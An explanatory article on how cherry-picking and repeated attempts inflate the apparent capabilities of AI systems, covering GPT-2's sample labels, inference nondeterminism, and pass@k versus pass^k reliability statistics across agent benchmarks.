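# How cherry-picking inflates the apparent capabilities of AI systems

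## What an AI demonstration shows and what it leaves out

AI systems give different results on different attempts at the same request, so whoever presents a system, usually the company that built it, can choose which results the public sees. Cherry-picking means choosing good results to show without saying enough about the rest. Curation is a broader term for any selection or editing of results before an audience sees them, whether or not the presenter discloses it. Both can make a system look more capable or dependable than it is in ordinary use. To judge how much more, the audience needs numbers that presenters often leave out, especially how many attempts they made and how many failed.

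OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 is a useful early example because the company disclosed how many tries some of its samples took. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced it with eight sample texts. The best known began with two sentences, written by a person, about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued them with a nine-paragraph news story that quoted an invented biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez. OpenAI labeled the story "machine-written, 10 tries", meaning that the researchers had the model continue the same two sentences ten times and published one of the results.

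The other seven samples also had labels giving the number of tries. Three came on the first try, including a battle scene with Legolas and Gimli. A story about Miley Cyrus shoplifting took two tries, and a homework essay on the US Civil War took five. A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. All eight published texts took 70 tries in total.

OpenAI also reported that the model produced reasonable samples "about 50% of the time" on topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and that it could do badly on technical or esoteric subjects. At a 50% success rate, it should almost never need 25 tries. The labels aren't enough to tell whether GPT-2 did much worse on the Kennedy and recycling prompts or the person choosing passed over several reasonable texts while looking for a better one.

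In a footnote, the team added that it had chosen the samples by hand and was "thus engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed them "not too unrepresentative of the sampling process". The labels give the number of tries at each prompt, but not how many prompts the team tried and then dropped.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check at the time whether the samples were typical, because the company held back the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse and released a much smaller one. In May 2019 it published about 250,000 outputs for each model size and setting, which are far better for judging typical quality than eight hand-picked samples. Even so, when See, Pappu and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 later that year in *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, they described the evidence for the quality of such models' writing as anecdotal.

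Current models are far stronger than GPT-2. METR measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a human expert, and *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that it found GPT-2 succeeded half the time only on tasks of about two seconds. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2026, METR's researchers were describing capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The output of these stronger models still varies, partly by design and partly because of arithmetic.

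### Why the same prompt gives different results

Some of the variation in a language model's answers is deliberate and comes from sampling. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token, it computes a probability for every token it knows, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when two small models were given the same prompts repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer.

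A model can give many different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token and the output should in theory never vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, Horace He describes giving one large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model returned 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

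He traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer kept only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 would come out as 1,250, and the remaining 3.4 would be lost. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the chips divide up and order their sums, so the same prompt goes through very slightly different arithmetic at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the output. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different text. All 1,000 Feynman answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

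*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips running a model can change its output. The effect is most pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of reasoning and change whether the final answer is right.

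Engineers can remove this kind of variation. He's team rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. Nearly all commercial services leave the variation in place, and users typically cannot set the temperature for reasoning models, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

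Even if a system always gave the same answer to the same prompt, a presenter could rephrase the prompt to get different answers and choose among them. In the drift experiments at temperature 0, repeating the exact prompt gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model. Slightly altering the prompt raised those figures to 57% and 27%.

For an agent, a system that takes many steps and uses tools, these differences add up to different outcomes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on 500 tasks, each of which asks the agent to repair a reported fault in a real software project and uses automated tests to check the repair. They ran every combination of three models, two kinds of supporting software and two temperature settings ten times. The best and worst scores for each combination differed by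 between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One agent at temperature 0 scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions.

### Attempts, success rates and budgets

A few terms help describe exactly what a demonstration omits. An attempt, also called a sample or generation, is one run of a system on one task or prompt. The success rate, p, is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Measuring it requires a definition of success. For code, a set of tests can provide one. For a story about unicorns, success depends on the reader's taste, and a reader who has just seen a good version may well become harder to please.

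The sampling budget is everything that went into getting a reported result: the number of attempts, the prompts and model versions the presenter tried, and the computing power used. The public knows that the unicorn story took ten attempts but doesn't know the rest of its budget, and knows no part of the budget for most product videos. The picker is the person, program or other model that chooses which attempt to keep.

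Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same task. A single genuine success proves only that the success rate is above zero. It could come from a system that works 95% of the time, or from one that works 5% of the time if the presenter made enough attempts.

In the coding experiments, one agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% all five times (pass^5). All three figures are accurate, and a company could put any of them in a headline.

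That agent is weak by the standards of late 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each task five times. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it consistently. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy had risen a great deal and reliability only a little. So a demonstration of something new and difficult may be better evidence than it used to be that the system can do it, but not much better evidence that it will succeed on the next attempt.

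### Where selection enters

A presenter can select at several points between the system and the audience:

- The output: the presenter makes several attempts at one prompt and shows the best, as OpenAI did with the unicorns.
- The prompt or task: the presenter tries many requests and shows the ones that the system happens to handle well.
- The take or the edit: in a filmed demonstration, the crew can shoot the scene again until it works, and then cut the pauses and mistakes.
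- The model version: a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes the score of whichever came out highest.
- The benchmark: out of the dozens of standard tests available, a developer reports those on which its model leads.
- The problems announced: a company sets its system to work on many open questions in mathematics or science and announces the ones it solved.

A presenter can select at more than one stage, and the effects compound. The unicorn story was one of ten attempts at its prompt, and that prompt was one of an unknown number of prompts tried.

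### Who relies on the results

Buyers have the most direct interest, because they need to know how well the system will ordinarily do on their own tasks. How much failure they can tolerate depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable running unattended. Andrej Karpathy, who spent about five years on self-driving cars at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a demo which works 90% of the time is "just the first nine", and that each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes the same amount of work. He trusts a demo a little more if visitors can try it themselves.

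High scores alone don't show that a model can do real work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its index of capabilities.

Journalists and their readers mostly learn about a new model from its maker's announcement. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan describes how the numbers in these announcements end up in excited headlines, and people then use them to decide which company is ahead and which model to use. Chan advises treating small differences as meaningless and, where possible, testing the model on the tasks one cares about.

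The same problem occurs in research. Bjarnason and colleagues note that most papers on agents use a single run per task and that too few report the number of runs. A reported rise in score from 31% to 33% can therefore come from a lucky run of an agent that has not improved, and other groups may spend months building on it.

For policymakers, the best result is sometimes the relevant one. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-2 samples had "substantial policy implications", and listed good uses, such as writing assistants and better dialogue systems, next to bad ones, such as fake news and automated spam. Hand-picked samples do not support all of these equally well. Somebody who wants one convincing fake article can generate ten and throw away nine, so the unicorn story was fair evidence of what GPT-2 made possible for that purpose. A person talking to a dialogue system sees every reply, so the ordinary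 success rate matters. Spam falls between the two, since the sender needs either a model that rarely fails or an easy way to discard its failures. OpenAI seems to have had something like this in mind when it released a larger version in May 2019, since it said it had considered "the role of humans in the text generation process", among other factors.

Selection can also be innocent. A writer who asks for ten drafts and keeps the best one gets a better draft and loses little by discarding the other nine. A presenter with two minutes will naturally show something that works. Chan, who is hard on the companies, also says that exaggerated claims need not come from deliberate deception, because even specialists find it difficult to know how well a model performs, and developers keep updating models without publishing new figures. But an audience that sees the best of 25 attempts without hearing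 about the other 24 is just as badly informed whether or not the team meant to mislead.

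## How many attempts it takes to get one good result

A presenter who needs only one success can get it from a system that nearly always fails. Suppose the system's success rate on a task is p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and N in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the probability of at least one success is

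1 − (1 − p)^N

A system that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of producing at least one success in 50 independent attempts. A presenter can then show that success and leave out the failures.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for at least a 50% chance of one success | Attempts for at least a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
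| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

If each attempt has a small probability p of success, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, so a system half as likely to succeed on each attempt needs about twice as many. These attempts may cost very little. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's attempts to fix bugs in real software projects cost an average of 0.72 cents each. At that price, the 59 attempts needed when p is 5% cost about 42 cents. Someone still has to find the success among the failures, which is easy when a program can test the results but can be hard otherwise.

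### When results are better or worse, not right or wrong

The quality of a generated story or video varies from one attempt to the next, with no fixed line between success and failure. The presenter shows the best attempt, and the more the attempts vary, the further the best one is above the average.

The usual model is the normal distribution, or bell curve. Its standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of attempts fall within one standard deviation of the average. The probability that all N attempts fall below some level x is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The average best result is therefore N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx, where φ is the height of the curve. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula that also covers the second-best result, the third-best and so on.

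The integral has no simple solution for general N, so people compute it numerically or use an approximation. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4, which is very close for any N from 2 to 100 million.

| Attempts (N) | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | √(2 ln N) |
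|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

Suppose readers give a system's stories an average of 60 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten stories would score about 75, the best of 100 about 85 and the best of 1,000 about 92. The gains shrink as the number of attempts grows. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds about 10 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 7.

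The last column shows a formula that people often quote for the expected maximum. It is an upper bound, and even at 1,000 attempts it is about half a standard deviation too high, so it's useful for quickly checking whether a claim is possible but not for estimating the gain. The exact figures assume that scores follow a bell curve. They become less reliable as N grows because they depend more on the rarest results, where real scores are least likely to follow the curve. For instance, a score with a maximum of 100 can't keep rising.

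The gain from selection is the figure in the table multiplied by the system's standard deviation, so it favours systems with more variable results. If one system averages 65 points with a standard deviation of 5, its best of ten attempts will score about 73. If another averages 60 with a standard deviation of 15, its best of ten will score about 83. The second system will look much better in a demonstration despite its lower average.

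### Measuring success within k attempts

For systems tested on many tasks, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) reports this measure for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100.

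Testers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious method is to make n attempts at a task, count the c successes, and use c/n in place of p in the formula. This estimate is too low on average. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, so pass@2 is 75%, and the tester makes two attempts. There is a 25% chance that both fail, which gives an estimate of 0%, a 50% chance that one succeeds, which gives 75%, and a 25% chance that both succeed, which gives 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%, because two failures put the estimate 75 points too low, while two successes put it only 25 points too high.

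Chen and colleagues used an estimator that removes this bias:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. If you write each of the n results on a card and draw k cards without putting any back, the fraction is the probability that all k are failures. In the small case above, the estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75% when weighted by their probabilities. For one success in ten attempts, the estimator gives a pass@5 of 50%, because five cards out of ten include the single success half the time. The obvious method gives 41%.

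*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports in its appendix that the obvious way to estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which is to put the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k, consistently gives too low a figure. The unbiased estimator is correct on average but can still be wrong in any one test, and it needs at least k attempts at each task.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

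Testers can also err by putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula, which usually makes the answer too high. Retries help only on tasks where the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and the average doesn't show how many tasks are like that. All three benchmarks in this table have an average success rate of 50%.

| Success rates across the tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
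|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 50% rate | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, to explain why computing pass@k from the average success rate gives an overestimate. As a task's success rate rises, further increases of the same size add less to its pass@k. Tasks with above-average success rates therefore raise the average pass@k by less than tasks with below-average rates lower it.

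Even a moderate difference in success rates between tasks can make estimates based on the average rate too high. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task, which makes up 75% of its tasks, and 80% of the time on the other kind. Its average success rate is 35%. If every task had that rate, the chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) would be 88%, but it is actually 75%.

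The tasks in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. DeepSWE-preview, a coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in one attempt and 52.9% in five. If it had the same 34.4% success rate on every task, five attempts would have solved 88% of them. Devstral-2, a stronger model in the same experiments, went from 63.5% to 76.2% with five attempts, but equal success rates across tasks would have given 99.4%. Many of its failures were on tasks that it fails nearly every time.

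Two systems with similar scores can gain very different amounts from retries, enough to change which one leads. In *LabInstruct*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave video models a picture of a laboratory bench and a written instruction, and asked for a video of the procedure. Missing one essential step halves a video's score, and missing two reduces it to zero. The main ranking of eight models used one video per task. For the top three models, the researchers then made two more videos for each of 40 tasks and kept the best of each task's three videos.

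| Model | First video | Best of three | Gain | Tasks where the first video was still the best or tied for best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 55.3 | 57.8 | 2.5 | 95% |
| Wan 3.0 | 53.7 | 64.8 | 11.1 | 85% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 52.8 | 66.8 | 14.0 | 80% |

MiniMax H3 went from first place to last because of a few tasks, as the final column shows. Extra attempts improved Seedance's result on only eight of the 40 tasks, by an average of about 70 points each, so most of the gain must have come from replacing failed videos with nearly complete ones. They improved MiniMax H3's result on two tasks, and when it failed a task, it usually failed again.

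With so few tasks, the exact gains are uncertain, and keeping the highest of three scores also keeps any grading errors that raised a score. But the ranking clearly depends on how many videos a user is willing to make. Somebody who will use the first video has a slight reason to prefer MiniMax H3, while Seedance 2.0 is the better choice for somebody who will make three and can tell which is right. A marketer could abuse the same data by counting the extra attempts for only one model. Seedance's best of three beats MiniMax H3's first videos by 11.5 points, and MiniMax H3's best of three beats Seedance's first videos by 5.

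### Attempts that depend on one another

The formulas so far apply only to independent attempts. Sending the same prompt again in a fresh session gives nearly independent attempts, because the model keeps no memory of its previous answer, but many other methods used in practice don't come close to independence.

Attempts that share something tend to succeed or fail together. An agent might write one plan and carry it out ten times, or a film-maker might generate ten endings for the same half-finished clip. If the plan is bad, all ten attempts fail. Suppose the system with a 5% success rate makes its 50 attempts in five groups of ten, and every attempt in a group has the same result. The presenter then effectively has five attempts, and the chance of at least one success falls from 92% to 23%.

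Correlation also reduces how much quality improves when you pick the best attempt, because choosing among attempts can't improve the part of their quality that they all share. If the correlation between attempts is r, the figures in the bell-curve table are multiplied by √(1 − r). The best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above average with no correlation, 1.09 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.49 at 0.9.

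Dependence between attempts can also help the presenter. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that their statistical model excludes methods in which the system learns from earlier attempts, such as repairing code after seeing why it failed. Suppose the success rate starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points after every failure. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then 56%, compared with 23% at a constant 5%. Presenters who rewrite the prompt after each failure benefit in the same way, though part of the credit is then their own.

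Testers can greatly inflate a score by treating connected results as independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse of the pass@k estimator in which n is the number of automated tests run on a single program and c is the number it passes. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed the task, but the misused formula gives it a pass@5 of 97.6%. A program that passes two of five tests gets 100%. On simulated agents, the misuse produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct scores were between 0 and 0.13. These simulations don't measure how common the mistake is. In a small trial on five real software tasks, a coding agent passed 80% of the tests on average but completed only one task in five.

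### What happens over thousands of attempts

Brown and colleagues ran the largest early study of how much repeated attempts improve a model's results. They had models make up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and 250 per task on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, which is the same as pass@k.

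DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software tasks with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best published system at the time solved 43% in one attempt, so a weaker model overtook it by making many more attempts. With 10,000 attempts, Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from solving 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems to 57%, and Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. More attempts don't always help, though. No model in the Pythia family solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

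These figures also show that the problems varied widely in difficulty. If Pythia-160M had a 0.27% chance on every mathematics problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but it solved 57%. Gemma-2B would have solved about 86% if its problems had been equally hard, but it solved 7.1%.

Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves followed a simple rule. If c is coverage after k attempts, then

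c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are constants, both negative, that the researchers fit separately for each model and benchmark. In other words, −log(c), which is nearly equal to the failure rate when coverage is high, shrinks as a power of k. Every tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. Researchers call such a relationship a power law. The fit was poor in some cases, most noticeably for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal mathematics proofs.

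That pattern is odd because the failure rate on any single problem after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used Brown's data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and found that each problem followed the exponential, while the power law appeared only in the average across problems.

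Schaeffer and colleagues traced the power law in the average failure rate to the hardest problems. After k attempts, the system has probably solved every problem whose success rate is well above 1/k, so the average failure rate depends mostly on how many problems have lower rates. If success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as in the second row of the earlier table, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. With more very hard problems, it falls more slowly. The researchers proved that a particular kind of concentration of success rates near zero is enough to produce a power law and, under mild conditions, is also necessary.

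So the power law depends on the mix of problems in a benchmark as well as on the model, and it doesn't guarantee that a given model will keep improving on a given problem. A presenter who chooses a single problem gets the much faster exponential improvement if the model has some real chance of solving it.

Researchers have since tried to predict results at large budgets from results at small ones, to save computing. Kazdan and colleagues argue that fitting a power law to a short curve is a bad way to make this prediction. Points on the curve share the same attempts, so they aren't independent. A curve can also look like one power law over the first hundred attempts, then follow a slower one once only the hardest problems remain.

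They instead fit a beta distribution, a curve describing how success rates vary across problems, directly to the counts of successes and failures. They also spent more of their attempts on the hardest problems, because an easy problem is almost certain to be solved at least once in 1,000 attempts whether its success rate is 25% or 75%. Their predictions came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

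Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, showed that n attempts per problem generally determine pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, only up to k = n. Adding more problems doesn't help, so any prediction for larger k rests partly on assumption. Suppose a model solves one problem once in 500 attempts on average and another once in 50,000. After 16 attempts at each, a tester will almost certainly have seen no success on either. Over 1,000 attempts, the model has an 86% chance of solving the easier problem and a 2% chance of solving the harder one.

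To gauge the size of this problem, Singh and Singh used Brown's published data to find which failure rates after 1,000 attempts were consistent with the results of 16. Across four pairings of model and benchmark, the highest possible failure rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. In one pairing, which used school mathematics problems, nearly all the remaining failure came from a single problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. Under one standard way of handling small counts, the beta method understated that remaining failure at least 85-fold. The absolute error was small because it concerned one problem out of 127, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who cared about that problem.

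Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested a more flexible version that combines up to four beta curves in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. Using 80 recorded attempts per task for 104 pairings of model and benchmark, they predicted results for 60 attempts from only five. Their method's error was two to ten times smaller than the error from putting c/n into the formula. Once they had as many attempts as the score called for, the direct estimator from the Codex paper was more accurate, and they recommend using it in that case. On 30 competition problems with five attempts each, their 95% confidence intervals for 60 attempts were 25 to 30 percentage points wide.

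## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A system with a 70% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.3^3), but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times (0.7^3). The first figure is pass@3 and the second is pass^3. When a company says its system "can do the task in three attempts", it is quoting pass@3, but a customer may well think it means pass^3.

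For a single task, pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. For a benchmark, testers calculate it for each task and average the results. Pass^k drops quickly as k grows, even for good systems. If attempts are independent, a system with a 90% success rate has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and a 99% success rate raises that chance to 90%.

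### Where pass^k comes from and how testers estimate it

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer service agents. The agent works for an online shop in 115 tasks and for an airline in 50. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent chats with it while looking up and changing records. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so pass^k also measures how well the agent handles different wordings of the same request.

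Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where tests can pick out one working program from many attempts. An AI agent handling an airline passenger's request to change a flight gets one attempt, and the airline needs it to handle the same request correctly for the next passenger too. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved about 61% of the shop's tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

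Models have improved much since 2024, but the arithmetic behind those two figures still applies. If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The real figure was much higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time. Calculating from the average success rate therefore underestimates pass^k and overestimates pass@k.

Yao and colleagues also gave an unbiased estimator. If a system succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is

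C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The card-drawing method from the previous section can also estimate pass^k, with successes in place of failures. Suppose a system succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and a tester wants pass^8. There are 45 ways to draw eight cards from ten, and only one contains all eight successes, so the estimate is 2.2%. Putting the observed 80% into p^k instead gives 16.8%.

The estimator is very noisy on a single task. If the true success rate is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, but this is what a tester who makes ten attempts will get:

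| Successes in ten attempts | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Simple estimate, (c/n)^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |

The unbiased estimates average exactly 16.8%, although any one of them can be badly wrong. The simple estimates vary less but average about 29%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the simple formula in effect counts the same recorded success more than once, as if each count were a fresh attempt. Over hundreds of tasks, the unbiased estimator's random errors mostly cancel out, but the simple estimator's upward bias remains.

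### Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

The most detailed recent figures come from Thinkingbox, a benchmark that Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, published in August 2026. It has 507 tasks in five invented businesses, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to a computer system. An attempt succeeds only if the agent leaves the company's records exactly as they should be, with nothing wrong, missing or extra. The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Four of them show how differently models with similar averages can behave:

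| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth of the 18 on one attempt but second on pass^20. Kimi-K3 was first on pass@20 but far behind on pass^20. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but fewer than one in five on all 20, so a presenter could truthfully use either figure to describe what it can do.

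The reason is in the last three columns. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 both failed roughly 42% of their attempts, but about 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failures were on tasks that it never solved, compared with 14% of Kimi-K3's. Most of Kimi-K3's failures were on 408 tasks that it solved only some of the time, with an average success rate of about 55%. On most of the benchmark, then, a single attempt by Kimi-K3 was almost as likely to fail as to succeed.

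Asking Kimi-K3 to try again will often work, but a second attempt seldom helps with GPT-6 Astra. A company that tests GPT-6 Astra first can learn which jobs not to give it. Some of the "never solved" tasks may be possible, though, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a task has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

The published pass^20 figures are slightly high. Li and colleagues used the simple formula because the unbiased one gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, and so can't distinguish between the weaker models. Under the simple formula, a task that a model solves 19 times out of 20 still counts as 36% of a success. Kimi-K3 solved 68 tasks all 20 times, which is 13.4% of the benchmark, but its published figure is 17.6%. Claude Opus 5's published 47.5% exactly matches the share of tasks it solved all 20 times, so that figure seems to come from the stricter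 count. GPT-6 Astra has 45.6% on that count.

Many of the failures would have been hard to notice. In 81% of the 79,853 failed attempts the researchers examined, from 12 models, the agent changed some record and ended the conversation normally. In 43%, the agent left a change in the database that the task didn't call for. The benchmark is also easier than real work in some respects. The simulated customer always cooperates and never changes its mind, and for 477 of the tasks the grading doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes.

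Extra training can improve reliability while leaving the best-case figure almost unchanged. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, before and after further training on similar tasks. Its pass@1 rose from 52% to 61%. Its pass^5 and pass^20, which require every attempt to succeed, also rose, but its pass@5 and pass@20, which require only one success, barely moved. The training mostly made the model more dependable at tasks it could already do. Anyone who checked only whether the model could ever solve each task would have concluded that the training did almost nothing.

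### Why the same system succeeds and then fails

In the coding experiments described earlier, Bjarnason and colleagues made 60,000 runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that total scores differed by up to six percentage points between identical set-ups. Most of the variation doesn't show in a benchmark total, because when one task goes from failing to passing between runs, another often goes from passing to failing.

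Results vary much more on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 was 37 percentage points higher than its pass^5, which means that five attempts would produce both successes and failures on 37% of tasks. Devstral-2, a much better agent, had a pass^5 of 49.1% and mixed results on about 27% of tasks.

In one of their examples, a small difference in wording was enough to change the outcome. An agent twice received the same request to change Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, with the temperature set to 0. Its first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. It then wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole folder, read more of the code and succeeded.

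Because of this noise, small improvements take many runs to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, testers need about nine full runs of each agent to reliably detect a real gain of two percentage points, and 36 to detect one point. A single run is usually enough to detect a gain of ten points.

Randomness in the model only partly explains why an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it on another attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. One agent, built on GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) and about 36% on all ten (pass^10). Removing the randomness from three smaller models made two of them more reliable and the third less so, since a model without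 randomness may repeat the same mistake on every attempt.

Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote each task to spell out what the grading program would check, the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 61% to 67%. People preparing a demonstration know exactly what result they want, so they can make a system look more reliable by spelling it out. Ordinary users don't know the grading rules and often write less careful instructions.

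People who choose which results to show also control the test conditions. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models three attempts at each of up to 300 office, media and consulting tasks. When the researchers made the agents' tools fail occasionally, as real services do, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) stayed fairly stable, but the share solved all three times (pass^3) fell by up to 24 percentage points. Even without these faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3.

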